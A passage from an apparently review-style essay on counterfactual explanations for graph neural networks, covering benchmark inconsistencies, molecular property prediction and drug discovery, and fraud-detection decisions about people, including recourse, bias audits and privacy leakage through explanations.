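When Villia and colleagues ran their baseline on BA-2Motifs, a model with 98 per cent accuracy changed its answer for 40 per cent of the graphs after an edit that left the motif alone. That figure follows from the proximity score. The search always succeeded with one edit, so the score is the share of graphs where that edit touched the motif. The result is evidence against their reason for blaming the explainers when edits miss the motif, which is that changing the prediction on these datasets requires changing the motif.

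One possible reason is that the model counts edges. A five-node ring has five edges, and adding one across it makes the six-edge house. The graphs average 25.49 edges, about what one would expect if ring graphs had 25 and house graphs 26. The nodes all have identical features, so a model that responded to the total number of edges could label nearly every graph correctly without detecting a ring or a house, and adding an edge anywhere to a ring graph would change its prediction from ring to house. Nobody seems to have checked whether this model works that way. If it does, an explainer that edits edges far from the motif describes the model correctly but gets a lower score for motif proximity.

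The same problem affects high scores. DR-CFGNN scored between 0.86 and 0.98 on these datasets, far above the other methods except on BA-4Motifs, where CF² scored higher, at 0.97. Its link predictor learns from the training graphs what each class looks like, so it tends to complete motifs whether or not the target model relies on them. Its explanations would lead a reader to conclude that the model had learned the motifs even if it hadn't, and an explainer should be able to reveal that.

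The retraining experiment by Kosan and colleagues suggested that several patterns in real data can support the same label. Kosan and colleagues also inspected explanations by eye, found that good scores didn't always agree with human judgement, and called for more datasets with known correct explanations. Such datasets would show what determines the label, but not what a particular model has learned.

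A target model whose rule is known avoids the difficulty. Prado-Romero and colleagues used one for Tree-Cycles, in a version where the task is to classify whole graphs. Their target model is an ordinary program that walks through the graph and reports whether it contains a cycle. Adding any edge to a tree creates a cycle, and deleting one edge breaks a single cycle, so the smallest counterfactual should usually be one edit. The explainers did badly:

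| Explainer | Validity | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to 5 per cent of node pairs | 0.55 | 92 |
| CF² | 0.47 | 31.5 |
| CLEAR | 0.53 | 80 |
| MEG | 0.53 | 160 |
| Abrate and Bonchi's search | 0.96 | 57 |
| Closest graph in the dataset | 1.00 | 50 |

CF²'s average explanation size of 31.5 edges and validity of 47 per cent exactly match the graphs' average number of edges and the share of them that contain a cycle. CF² apparently deleted every edge, which removes any cycle but can't change the prediction for a tree. The test is unfair to gradient methods, because the classifier is a program that walks through the graph and has no gradients. It is fair to methods that need only queries, but the best of those still made far more than one edit.

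### Predictions about single nodes

For node classification, Villia and colleagues compared CF-GNNExplainer, CF² and D4Explainer on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and the citation networks Cora and PubMed. They report no results for D4Explainer on the citation networks. Each cell gives validity, then the average number of edits.

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 1.00 / 1.1 | 0.69 / 22.9 | 0.53 / 34.9 |
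| Tree-Cycles | 0.39 / 1.0 | 0.35 / 4.7 | 1.00 / 1.3 |
| Cora | 1.00 / 2.7 | 0.04 / 1.2 | – |
| PubMed | 1.00 / 2.3 | 0.88 / 6.6 | – |

CF-GNNExplainer, the oldest and simplest of the three, did best on three of the four datasets. It took 1 to 2.5 seconds per node, while D4Explainer took 8 to 13. D4Explainer did best on the fourth dataset, Tree-Cycles, probably because it can add edges, and a node outside a ring may need new edges to look like part of one.

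On Cora, CF² found a counterfactual for 4 per cent of the papers and CF-GNNExplainer found one for all of them, although both methods can only delete. CF²'s search therefore missed counterfactuals that existed. CF-GNNExplainer's perfect score is also surprising, because deletion changed only 42 per cent of Cora predictions in the experiments in *ATEX-CF*. Those experiments allowed at most five edits, but that limit doesn't explain the gap, because CF-GNNExplainer averaged fewer than three.

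Minimality scores on these datasets are hard to interpret. On Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer always deleted just one edge, the smallest possible change, yet it scores 0.50. In the results for whole graphs, one-edit explanations score 1. The two sets of results seem to use different ways of counting subsets, so their scores aren't comparable.

CF-GNNExplainer had a motif proximity of 0.59 on Tree-Cycles and 0.64 on BA-Shapes. On a stricter test used by Kosan and colleagues, which counts only deleted edges that belong to the motif, it scored 100 per cent on Tree-Cycles and 92 per cent on BA-Shapes.

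### The same explainer in different studies

Discrepancies of this kind are common. CF-GNNExplainer's validity on Tree-Cycles was 79 per cent in the original paper by Lucic and colleagues, 50 per cent in GNNX-BENCH and 39 per cent in the 2026 comparison. On BA-Shapes the order reverses, with 61, 63 and 100 per cent. On BBBP, three groups obtained these validities:

| Explainer | Prado-Romero and colleagues | De Sanctis and colleagues | Villia and colleagues |
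|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 85% | 25% | 22% |
| CLEAR | 87% | 23% | – |
| RSGG-CE | – | 23% | 34% |
| D4Explainer | – | 21% | 90% |
| XPlore | – | 82% | – |

CF² reached 85 per cent with an average of 25.7 edits on molecules that average 26 bonds, so it had again deleted nearly everything. Changing 5 per cent of node pairs at random also reached 85 per cent.

In the column for De Sanctis and colleagues, four quite different explainers score between 21 and 25 per cent, as does CF-GNNExplainer, at 22. These scores are suspiciously similar, and they are close to the share of molecules in BBBP that can't cross into the brain, about 24 per cent. The target model probably predicts "crosses" for almost any damaged molecule, so these explainers succeed on the minority class and fail on the rest. If so, the scores mostly reflect the balance of classes in the dataset.

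Each group trained its own target model, and the models' accuracy on BBBP was 86, 99 and 82 per cent respectively. A ranking of explainers from one study is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on another model, even for the same data. Villia and colleagues blame the lack of standard benchmarks and repeat a suggestion by Prado-Romero and colleagues that the field should hold public competitions.

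Explainers also differ in how much their explanations change when the input changes slightly. *A Completion-Aware Framework* tested this by altering about one edge or node per graph without changing the prediction, then explaining the graph again. For RSGG-CE, the old and new sets of edits overlapped by 4 to 7 per cent. For CF², the overlap ranged from 30 to 83 per cent, depending on the dataset.

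### Evidence from people

Prado-Romero and colleagues list nineteen measures that researchers have used or proposed for graph counterfactuals, and none involves human participants. Lučić's thesis, for example, evaluates CF-GNNExplainer only with computed measures. Its next chapter tests explanations on real users, but for a different application.

Two studies asked people about explanations. One of them, *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021), introduced the explainer GNN-MOExp and examined how two properties affect whether people accept an explanation. Simulatability is high when the explanation alone leads to the same prediction, as a factual explanation should. Counterfactual relevance is high when removing the explanation changes the prediction a lot. When simulatability was high, high counterfactual relevance made people more willing to accept the explanation. This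 supports methods like CF² that require both properties, but only as far as acceptance goes, since people may accept an explanation without understanding the model any better.

Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models*, gave a language model the original graph, the counterfactual graph and a description of the dataset, and asked it to explain why a node's class had changed. Automatic checks compared its account with the two graphs on facts such as the node's neighbours and its new class, but didn't test the reasons it gave for the change, which it may have invented. People then rated, from 1 to 5, only the texts that had passed at least five of six checks, so their scores describe the better outputs. They preferred texts based on changed features to those based on changed edges. This is discouraging because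 counterfactual methods for graphs mostly edit edges, although the study doesn't establish whether edges are harder to understand or just harder to write about.

Neither study had people use a graph counterfactual for a task, such as predicting the model's answer for a similar graph or choosing what to change in their own situation. Other researchers may have run such experiments, but the papers that introduce and compare the main explainers don't cite any results from them.

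## Molecules: chemistry and drug discovery

A chemist can often make an edited molecule and measure its properties, whereas nobody can undo account U's dealings with a and b. Chemistry is therefore a good field for testing whether a counterfactual that is true of a model is also true of the world. Papers on graph counterfactuals take many of their examples from chemistry, but few report any laboratory work.

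### Why chemistry is the usual example

A molecule is already a graph, so researchers don't have to decide what counts as an edge, as Snapchat's engineers did for their users. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* (2026) describes how Stokes and colleagues trained a GNN on measurements of how well 2,335 compounds stopped *E. coli* from growing, then used it to find halicin, an antibiotic that works by a new mechanism.

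Chemists can also treat an edit as a suggestion for how to change a molecule. Bechtoldt and Bender suggest that counterfactuals could point to edits that neutralise a toxicophore, a group of atoms that makes a compound toxic. *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules* (Wellawatte, Seshadri and White, 2022) introduced the explainer MMACE and compared its output to the pairs of similar molecules with opposite activity that chemists already use. A 2026 review, *From Generative Molecular Design to Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, argues that explanations must make chemical sense if predictions are to influence experiments. It finds counterfactuals often easier to interpret than importance scores for individual features.

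### A worked example from MMACE

Wellawatte and colleagues trained a graph convolutional network to predict whether a compound inhibits HIV. The data covered more than 40,000 compounds. Only 3.5 per cent were active, so the researchers gave those extra weight in training. The model's AUC was 0.79, while the best models at the time scored 0.95 or more.

Wellawatte and colleagues then used MMACE to explain the prediction for a compound that the model labelled active. MMACE generated thousands of slightly altered versions of the molecule and kept those that the model labelled inactive. In one of the three it returned, a tertiary amine had replaced an amide at the end of the molecule. In an amide, the nitrogen is bonded to a carbon that has a double bond to oxygen. Other counterfactuals also suggested that this part of the molecule matters, and Wellawatte and colleagues infer that the amide contributes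 significantly to the activity. One possible reason is that the amide's oxygen can form a hydrogen bond with a protein, and the replacement removes this oxygen.

The three counterfactuals aren't enough to support this inference. More than 96 per cent of the compounds in the data are inactive, so an edit almost anywhere in the molecule might have made the model predict "inactive". Wellawatte and colleagues note that counterfactuals are easier to find for the rarer class. The amide stands out only if similar edits elsewhere usually leave the prediction unchanged. MMACE could report how often they do without running the model again, because it already has predictions for all the altered molecules, including those whose prediction stayed the same.

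Another of their examples concerns the blood–brain barrier, which keeps many compounds out of the brain. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted that a molecule would not cross it. Two of the three counterfactuals removed the molecule's carboxylic acid group, and the third replaced it with an alcohol and longer carbon chains. Wellawatte and colleagues stated the explanation as "It would cross the blood–brain barrier if the carboxylic acid were removed."

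### Claims about the model and claims about the molecule

That sentence describes the molecule, but the computation showed only that the random forest would change its prediction. Wellawatte and colleagues make the same shift in the HIV example, writing that the molecule with the amine "will not be active".

The claim about the molecule may still be true, because carboxylic acids usually carry a negative charge in the blood and charged molecules cross the barrier poorly. But chemists know this independently of the model. When they have no such knowledge, which is when they would most like to learn from a model, they have to rely on the model being right about a molecule that nobody has measured.

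A chemist who wants to use the edited molecule must also assume that someone can make it, that it is stable, and that the edit does not spoil another property that matters.

### Is the model right about the edited molecule?

Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2025), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification*, call a counterfactual truthful if the property itself changes along with the prediction. For a model that predicts a quantity, let $y$ and $\hat y$ be the true and predicted values for the original molecule, and $y'$ and $\hat y'$ those for the edited one. The errors are $\epsilon=|y-\hat y|$ and $\epsilon'=|y'-\hat y'|$, and the counterfactual is truthful if

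$$[\,y-\epsilon,\;y+\epsilon\,]\cap[\,y'-\epsilon',\;y'+\epsilon'\,]=\emptyset .$$

Each interval contains both the true and the predicted value. If the intervals don't overlap, the true values must differ in the direction the model predicted. Suppose the original molecule has a true value of 2.0 and a predicted value of 2.2, so its interval runs from 1.8 to 2.2. An edit raises the prediction to 3.5. If the true value of the edited molecule is 3.0, its interval runs from 2.5 to 3.5 and the counterfactual is truthful. If the true value is 2.7, the interval runs from 1.9 to 3.5 and the counterfactual fails because the intervals overlap, even though the true value rose.

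Checking whether a counterfactual is truthful requires the true property value for molecules that nobody has made. Teufel and colleagues therefore used an estimate of logP, which a program can calculate for any molecule and which measures how much more readily a compound dissolves in oil than in water. They generated every chemically valid molecule one edit away from the original and used the ten whose predictions changed most as counterfactuals. When they averaged the predictions of three GNNs, about 95 per cent of the counterfactuals were truthful. With a single GNN that also estimated its own uncertainty, 77 per cent were truthful, though this varied a lot between runs.

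Discarding the counterfactuals with the most uncertain predictions raised these figures by four to nine percentage points, but the filter made some mistakes. For benzoic acid, it removed a molecule with an unusual oxygen-nitrogen bond but kept another odd molecule whose predicted logP was badly wrong. For aspirin, it removed a counterfactual that the model had predicted accurately.

Calculated logP is close to a best case because a GNN can learn the formula almost perfectly. Even the weaker GNN explained 98 per cent of the variation in logP among test molecules. On measured data, the same type of GNN explained 88 per cent of the variation in solubility and 74 per cent for a measure of lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat). Teufel and colleagues couldn't measure truthfulness on the measured data, but it is probably well below 95 per cent. The filter would also help less with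 lipophilicity, where the uncertainty estimates had a correlation of only 0.15 with the actual errors.

An explainer that looks for the largest change in the prediction will favour molecules for which the model errs in that direction. The model's predictions for these counterfactuals may therefore be less accurate than its predictions on average.

One remedy is to propose only molecules like those the model was trained on. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of a molecule with fragments generated by a model to be chemically reasonable, instead of blanking it out. *Contrastive explanations for machine learning predictions in chemistry* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2025) builds new molecules by swapping in substituents (the groups attached to a molecule's core) from the dataset, or similar cores from a library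 of more than a million known compounds. Lamens and Bajorath checked that these molecules were about as similar to the training data as the test compounds were, and that their random forests were about as confident on both. These checks are sensible, but a model can still be confident and wrong about a molecule similar to its training data.

### Activity cliffs

Similar molecules usually behave similarly, but sometimes a tiny structural change alters a compound's activity tenfold or more. Chemists call two compounds that differ in this way an activity cliff. Counterfactual explainers search for the smallest edit that changes the predicted label, so they tend to return either apparent cliffs or edits to molecules that were already near the classification threshold.

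If "active" means that a compound works at 1 micromolar or less, compounds that work at 0.9 and 1.1 micromolar get different labels, but no chemist would care about the difference in potency. Repeated measurements of one compound can disagree by more than that, and Lamens and Bajorath average them if they are within a factor of ten. At a real activity cliff, the edit might change the required concentration from 0.1 to 50 micromolar. An explanation that gives only the two labels doesn't distinguish these cases, so it should also give the predicted potencies.

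Models also tend to be least reliable at activity cliffs. A GNN usually gives similar vectors, and therefore similar predictions, to two molecules that share nearly all their atoms and bonds. Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 methods on data for 30 biological targets. All of them struggled with cliff compounds, and the deep-learning methods did worse than simpler models that used hand-designed molecular descriptors. If a model fails to predict a real cliff, the explainer will propose a large edit when adding one methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens) would have been enough. If the model predicts a cliff that doesn't exist, the explainer will return a tiny edit that has no effect in the laboratory.

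*Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery With Predictive Insights From Explainable AI* (Sturm, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of this kind. The paper is about aggregation, in which small molecules clump together in solution and disrupt proteins, making them look like promising drugs in screening tests. Experiments had shown that one azacarbazole (a compound with several fused rings) aggregates and another does not, though they differ by a single methyl group. Sturm and colleagues say this isn't chemically intuitive.

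Their GNN, MEGAN, labelled both compounds correctly, probably because both were in its training data. It also marks atoms as evidence for or against aggregation. For the compound that aggregates, it gave the methyl group little weight and mainly marked parts of the rings that both compounds share. A counterfactual explanation would consist of only the methyl group. A chemist could act on the counterfactual, but might learn more about the mechanism from the marks on the rings, if the marks are right.

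### Testing a counterfactual in the laboratory

Sturm and colleagues also synthesised and tested one of their counterfactuals. They started from clioquinol, a known aggregator, and used MEGAN to find a similar molecule that it predicted would not aggregate. The new molecule did not aggregate when tested.

This is the kind of evidence the field mostly lacks, but it covers only one molecule. MEGAN correctly classified 82 per cent of 3,000 test compounds, half of which were aggregators, so most of its predictions should hold up in the laboratory anyway. Most small molecules also don't aggregate. Sturm and colleagues cite estimates that 15 to 20 per cent of those in public databases do under standard screening conditions, though the share is presumably higher among close relatives of a known aggregator. A stronger test would compare several counterfactuals with molecules that had equally small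 edits but that MEGAN predicted would still aggregate. If most of the counterfactuals didn't aggregate and most of the other molecules did, the explanations would have identified changes that really affect aggregation.

They also used quantum-chemical calculations to check whether MEGAN's sensitivity to small changes had a physical basis. They took twelve variants of pyridine, a simple ring containing one nitrogen atom, and calculated how strongly two copies of each attract one another. The four that MEGAN labelled aggregators attracted each other more strongly than the other eight, by at least 1.5 kilocalories per mole. When a hydroxyl group (OH) is next to the nitrogen, two molecules can form two hydrogen bonds with each other, and MEGAN predicted aggregation. When it is in another position, only one bond can form, and MEGAN predicted no aggregation. Nobody has measured whether these twelve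 compounds aggregate, but the calculations give some support for the predictions that doesn't depend on the GNN.

Many counterfactuals could not be tested in this way because nobody could make the molecules or would have reason to. MMACE guarantees that each atom has an allowed number of bonds, but not that the molecule is stable. Its results also depend on which symbols the search may use. When Wellawatte and colleagues allowed every symbol in their training data, the top counterfactual for making one molecule more soluble contained a copper ion. They considered this uninformative and recommend a short list of common elements, though they acknowledge that the choice is subjective.

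They also searched PubChem, a public database of compounds, so that every counterfactual would be a molecule already reported. For the cancer drug Gleevec, which barely enters the brain, they found two compounds that their model predicted would enter it. These were less similar to Gleevec than the molecules MMACE usually generates are to their starting molecules, but a chemist may well accept a larger change if the compound is known to exist.

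### What else the edit changes

Prado-Romero and colleagues illustrate drug repurposing with an imaginary system that predicts cephalexin will not cure infections such as dental abscesses. The system's counterfactual explanation is that a modified molecule, amoxicillin, would. They describe the modification as removing atoms and turning six-sided rings into five-sided ones, and say it would produce the aminopenicillins, the class of antibiotics that includes amoxicillin.

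Pharmacology supports only part of this. Cephalexin and amoxicillin both have a four-membered ring joined to a larger one, which has six members in cephalexin and five in amoxicillin. But changing cephalexin to amoxicillin increases the number of atoms from 41 to 44. Changing it to ampicillin, another aminopenicillin, would be a smaller change, because ampicillin has amoxicillin's five-membered ring but the same side chain as cephalexin, without amoxicillin's extra hydroxyl group. Doctors were using ampicillin in the early 1960s, before cephalexin was available.

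Cephalexin is also a useful antibiotic, which dentists prescribe for some patients who can't take penicillins. Many staphylococci make an enzyme that destroys amoxicillin but has much less effect on cephalexin. Of the two, only amoxicillin works against enterococci, so changing one drug into the other gains some uses and loses others. A model that predicts a single label, such as "treats this infection", can't represent that trade-off, and neither can its counterfactuals.

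The problem also arises with real models. *Multiscale-Aware Graph Embedding Approach Uncovers LC-61, a Potent Anti-Leishmania infantum Compound* (2026) describes a GNN that predicts activity against the parasite that causes leishmaniasis. The researchers explained its predictions by replacing parts of each molecule with chemically similar groups and recording how the prediction changed. Nitro groups attached to aromatic rings were among the groups that supported activity, but toxicologists associate them with mutations. A counterfactual from a mutagenicity model might therefore remove the group on which the antiparasitic effect depends.

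Lamens and Bajorath work on a task in which two effects are part of the label. Their models predict whether a compound is selective between two closely related dopamine receptors, meaning that it is at least 100 times more potent at one than at the other. This matters because drugs that act on the D2 receptor often disturb movement. They don't require the label to change. They measure how far an edit shifts the model from the predicted class towards a chosen alternative:

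$$\delta=\frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}}+p_{\text{foil}}}-\frac{q_{\text{fact}}}{q_{\text{fact}}+q_{\text{foil}}}.$$

The "fact" is the predicted class, the "foil" is the alternative, and $p$ and $q$ are the model's probabilities before and after the edit. Suppose a model gives a compound a probability of 0.6 of being non-selective and 0.2 of being selective for D4, and an edit changes these to 0.3 and 0.6. The non-selective class's share of the two probabilities falls from 0.75 to 0.33, a shift of 0.42. A chemist can use this number to rank replacements by how far they move the prediction towards selectivity, including those that don't change the predicted label.

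### The disputed cause in the Mutag data

Researchers often judge explainers for molecules by whether they find the group that causes mutations, which assumes that everybody knows the cause. Tan and colleagues counted how many of the 4,337 molecules in the usual dataset contain nitrobenzene, the group they treat as the true explanation:

| | Contains nitrobenzene | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 448 | 1,953 |
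| Not mutagenic | 83 | 1,853 |

Nitrobenzene is a strong warning sign, since 84 per cent of the molecules that contain it are mutagenic. But 51 per cent of the molecules without it are mutagenic too. It is therefore risky to claim that a molecule would not cause mutations without its nitrobenzene, even when removing the group changes a model's prediction. The comparison is rough, because the molecules without nitrobenzene are not edited copies of those with it.

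By the same counts, nitrobenzene alone is a poor predictor of the dataset's labels. A model that predicted "mutagenic" for all molecules containing nitrobenzene and no others would be right for 53 per cent of the molecules, while always predicting "mutagenic" would be right for 55 per cent. A GNN with useful accuracy must have learned other patterns, so a benchmark that expects nitrobenzene may mark correct explanations as wrong.

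Researchers also disagree about whether amino groups (NH₂) cause mutagenicity. Luo and colleagues, who introduced PGExplainer, treated both nitro and amino groups as true causes and dropped the mutagenic molecules that had neither. Tan and colleagues reject amino groups as a cause. Their argument about missing liver enzymes relies on a paper by Debnath and colleagues, and they also cite Lin and colleagues, who found that amino groups had very little correlation with the labels.

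The appeal to Debnath and colleagues seems to come from confusing two datasets. Their paper is the source of the small MUTAG set of 188 molecules. The larger set matches the one in *Derivation and Validation of Toxicophores for Mutagenicity Prediction* by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi (2005), which has 4,337 molecules, 2,401 of them mutagenic, as in the table. Kazius and colleagues list amino groups attached to aromatic rings among the main toxicophores. The low correlation is still a fair point, but counting all amino groups together may hide the effect of those on aromatic rings. Some amino groups probably cause mutagenicity and others do not, so explainers' scores on this dataset depend on which ones a benchmark treats as causes.

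### The antibiotic study

The best-known success of GNN explanations in drug discovery did not use counterfactuals. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, tested whether 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether they harmed human cells. They trained GNNs on the results to predict both properties for 12,076,365 other compounds.

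Wong and colleagues then looked for substructures, which they call rationales, that could account for high predicted antibiotic activity. Rationales are factual explanations, not counterfactual ones. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and active compounds were more common among those that shared a rationale. One group of compounds worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

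Bechtoldt and Bender cite this study as a case in which the substructures, rather than the twelve million predictions, guided the discovery. It is good evidence that explanations can help chemists find drugs, but it doesn't show that counterfactual explanations would have done the same. Wong and colleagues needed to sort candidates into families with a common core, and a minimal counterfactual is poorly suited to that because it may include only a bond or two of the core. Counterfactuals are better suited to later work, when chemists have a promising compound and want to know which parts they can change without losing its activity.

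## Decisions about people: social networks, fraud and the law

Classifying people with GNNs raises two difficulties that classifying molecules does not. The person affected may want to contest or change the decision, and the links that explain it also involve other people.

### Systems that judge people by their links

Fraud detection is the best-documented use, and Alipay and Weixin Pay both run GNNs for it. *Grad* describes how WeChat Pay first screens every user against a blacklist and a set of fraud rules and blocks anyone who matches. For the remaining users, the company builds several networks from logged activity and uses a GNN to detect fraud in them. In a live test, Grad's AUC was 93.3, compared with 78.0 and 80.3 for two models already in service. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) also lists uses in detecting credit-card fraud, money laundering and fake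 reviews. It notes that compliance rules in this area require auditable decisions, which limits how freely a company can deploy an opaque model.

Fewer systems are documented for account moderation. In 2021 Facebook engineers described Deep Entity Classification, which looks for abusive accounts by combining data about each account with data about its direct and indirect neighbours. Fixed formulas pool the neighbours' data, so it isn't strictly a GNN, but it puts account holders in the same position as the holder of U. The engineers estimated that it cut the number of abusive accounts by 27 per cent beyond what other methods had caught.

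The moderation case in the literature on graph counterfactuals is invented. Prado-Romero and colleagues imagine a social network user who loses her account for trying to sell drugs. The counterfactual explanation is that she would have kept it if she hadn't posted about drug sales. This explanation concerns her posts, not her links, so an explainer for non-graph data could have produced it.

Friend recommendation also depends on links, and Snapchat's use of a GNN for it is documented. Prado-Romero and colleagues also mention Facebook's friend suggestions, but they only assume a GNN would suit the task, since Facebook's algorithm is proprietary. Missing a recommendation usually matters much less than losing access to a payment account.

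### Recourse for the person affected

Recourse means changes that a person could make to get a different decision. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) lists three requirements for recommended changes: they must be possible in the real world, account for how changing one thing affects others, and demand only reasonable effort.

An explanation of a decision may not meet these requirements. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of Mario, a homeowner whose loan application is rejected. Mario may ask which factors led to the rejection, or how to improve his chances next time. "If your annual income were $10,000 higher, your loan would have been approved" answers the first question. Answering the second requires knowing what Mario can do and what else would change if he did it. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), which covers more than 50 technical papers, describes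 the difference between these two answers as a common theme that researchers often overlook.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models the second question with a causal diagram, in which a recommended action affects both the person's recorded features and the outcome the model is meant to predict. The method assumes the diagram is already known. On a payment platform, the diagram would have to include how other people react when an account stops dealing with them.

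"Had you not dealt with a and b, the model would not have labelled you suspicious" answers the first question from U's holder, but it is no use as advice because the payments have already happened. It would help only if the platform ignored old transactions, so that U's links to a and b eventually expired. For now, U's holder can only add links, and the smallest addition that would clear U is to deal with two clean strangers. Removing links can't clear account V. Its holder's best option is to dispute the report behind V's own flag.

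U's holder might also want to dispute a report. Removing the flag from any one of a, b or c would clear U, so one false report about somebody else may have determined U's label. But the holder may not know about the report and probably has no right to have it corrected.

Following the advice can also harm others. Suppose a has dealt only with U. If U could drop a, a's score would rise from 1/2 to 1, because a would lose its only clean contact. If the report against a was false, following the advice would make an innocent person look more suspicious. Changing one's own income has no such direct effect on others.

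Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, criticise counterfactual advice in general. They identify four assumptions behind it:

- Changes to a feature correspond to actions that a person can take.
- The distribution of the training data is enough to compare the sizes of changes to different features.
- An action taken to change this decision has no effect on the rest of the person's life.
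- The model stays the same, has only two outcomes and responds in a consistent direction, so that going further than advised does no harm.

All four are doubtful for U. U can't change its past links, and counting edits gives a link to a stranger the same weight as a link to a relative. Dropping a business partner to satisfy a fraud model could harm the account holder more than the label does. Dropping more links than advised can also backfire. Even if the holder could drop a and b, also dropping d to be safe would make U suspicious again, because d is a clean contact.

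Barocas and colleagues also point out that whoever chooses which counterfactual to give a person has power over that person. U can have hundreds of thousands of equally small counterfactuals. A platform that wanted to avoid complaints about false reports could truthfully tell the holder about two strangers without mentioning a, b or c.

### Checking for bias

An auditor can ask whether a model would have labelled a person differently if they had belonged to another group. Prado-Romero and colleagues suggest doing this with a dataset of banned users that records race. The model discriminates if it banned someone it would not have banned had they been of another race.

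On a graph, a model can pass this test and still treat groups very differently. Suppose people on the payment platform deal only with members of their own group, and 40 per cent of accounts in one group have flags, compared with 10 per cent in the other. If flags fall independently within each group, the averaging model labels about 18 per cent of the first group's accounts with four contacts and no flag of their own as suspicious, compared with 0.4 per cent of such accounts in the second. The model doesn't use group as an input, so changing the group recorded for one account changes no label, and the auditor finds nothing. If many of the reports in the first group are malicious, that prejudice also affects the labels of people whom nobody has reported.

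Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that it may not be possible to change a person's race or gender while holding everything else about them fixed, because race and gender shape people's circumstances and how others treat them. Anyone who uses such a counterfactual therefore has to say what they take the category to be and which similar world they are comparing with the actual one. In the payment example, U's holder would probably have had different contacts if they had belonged to the other group, so an audit has to decide whether to change those too.

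A better audit would compare groups as well as individuals. For instance, it could measure how many edits are needed to clear a typical account in each group, and how often those edits involve other people's flags. This would reveal the gap in the example above, though it wouldn't settle whether a difference is unfair.

Auditors may also lack data on race, because platforms often don't record it and EU law restricts its use. Since July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has allowed companies that build or use AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, if strictly necessary. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it, so the rule helps a company's own auditors more than outside ones.

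### Debugging the model

Developers are the easiest group to serve because they have the weights, may already have lawful access to the accounts concerned, and don't need the edits to be achievable. A developer who saw that two new clean contacts clear U would learn that fraudsters can dilute their scores. A developer who saw that a single report about a can decide U's label would have reason to think the platform should check reports more carefully or give them less weight. Both findings would be useful even if they were never shared with the holder of U.

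### Other people's data

A counterfactual about links can disclose information about other people, whereas one about income discloses nothing new about anybody except the applicant. Suppose the holder of U learns that the model would not have labelled U suspicious without its links to a and b, and already knows the averaging rule and that U has no flag. Since U is suspicious, at least three of its four contacts must have flags. Since removing a and b clears it, at most one of c and d can have a flag. The two-link explanation therefore reveals that a and b both have flags, as does exactly one of c and d.

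A counterfactual for a two-layer model can reveal dealings between strangers. If a, b and c have each dealt with another flagged account, the model gives U a score of 0.52. Deleting the link between a and its other contact lowers the score to 0.49 and clears U. No counterfactual can be smaller than this single deletion, but giving it to the holder of U would reveal a payment between two other people.

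Researchers have shown that such leaks are practical for other kinds of GNN explanation. *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations* (2022) describes five attacks that reconstruct a private graph from explanations of which features mattered for each node. Adding noise to the explanations made one attack no better than guessing while keeping about 75 per cent of the true explanation. But Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra (2026), in *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations*, trained a diffusion model to remove such noise. At a commonly used noise level, the model distinguished linked from unlinked pairs of nodes with an AUC above 0.7 on five of seven datasets. Only much heavier noise brought the AUC close to chance. Both papers studied feature explanations rather than counterfactuals, which show links directly.

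Yao and Zhao (2026), in *Where Privacy Belongs*, deal with counterfactuals directly. They use differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any single link can affect what a mechanism $\mathcal M$ releases. For any two graphs $G$ and $G'$ that differ in one link, and any set of outputs $O$, it requires

$$P(\mathcal M(G)\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\mathcal M(G')\in O).$$

Yao and Zhao show that two obvious approaches to protecting privacy fail. Adding noise to the graph before running the explainer changed the model's prediction for 60 to 92 per cent of the nodes they wanted to explain, and 23 to 37 per cent of the resulting counterfactuals didn't work on the true graph. Adding noise to the finished explanation gave an $\varepsilon$ (smaller means more private) of about 7 for each entry but 256 to 753 for the whole explanation, which is almost no protection.

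Their own method, PrivCFS, works as follows:

1. Take up to 12 possible links of the node from an older, public version of the graph, along with some of the node's features.
2. Treat every small combination of deletions as a candidate, whether or not the links still exist. Deleting a link that doesn't exist has no effect.
3. Give each candidate a score $u$. It is 0 if the prediction doesn't change, and otherwise at least 0.7, with more for fewer edits and for links that really exist. Returning nothing scores 0.2.
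4. Choose one candidate at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon u/2}$.

With $\varepsilon=8$, a candidate that scores 0.9 is about 37 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0. An attacker trying to tell from the output whether a link existed did no better than chance on average, and had an AUC of 0.59 in the worst case. The formal guarantee is much weaker, since $e^8$ is about 3,000. Each further explanation also uses up more of the privacy budget.

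PrivCFS would not suit the payment platform well. It needs a public version of part of the graph, and payment records are secret. It treats features as public, so it wouldn't protect the flags on a and b. On a graph of 15,000 nodes, 4 per cent of the counterfactuals it returned didn't work, so a small share of people would get a false explanation.

Prado-Romero and colleagues suggest filtering explanations through a set of privacy rules, either during the search or afterwards. But if the rules forbid naming flagged contacts, the filter will steer the explainer towards the two clean strangers. A simpler option is to describe links without naming them, for example "several of your contacts have reports against them". This hides much less from someone with four contacts than from someone with four hundred.

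### Advice that fraudsters can use

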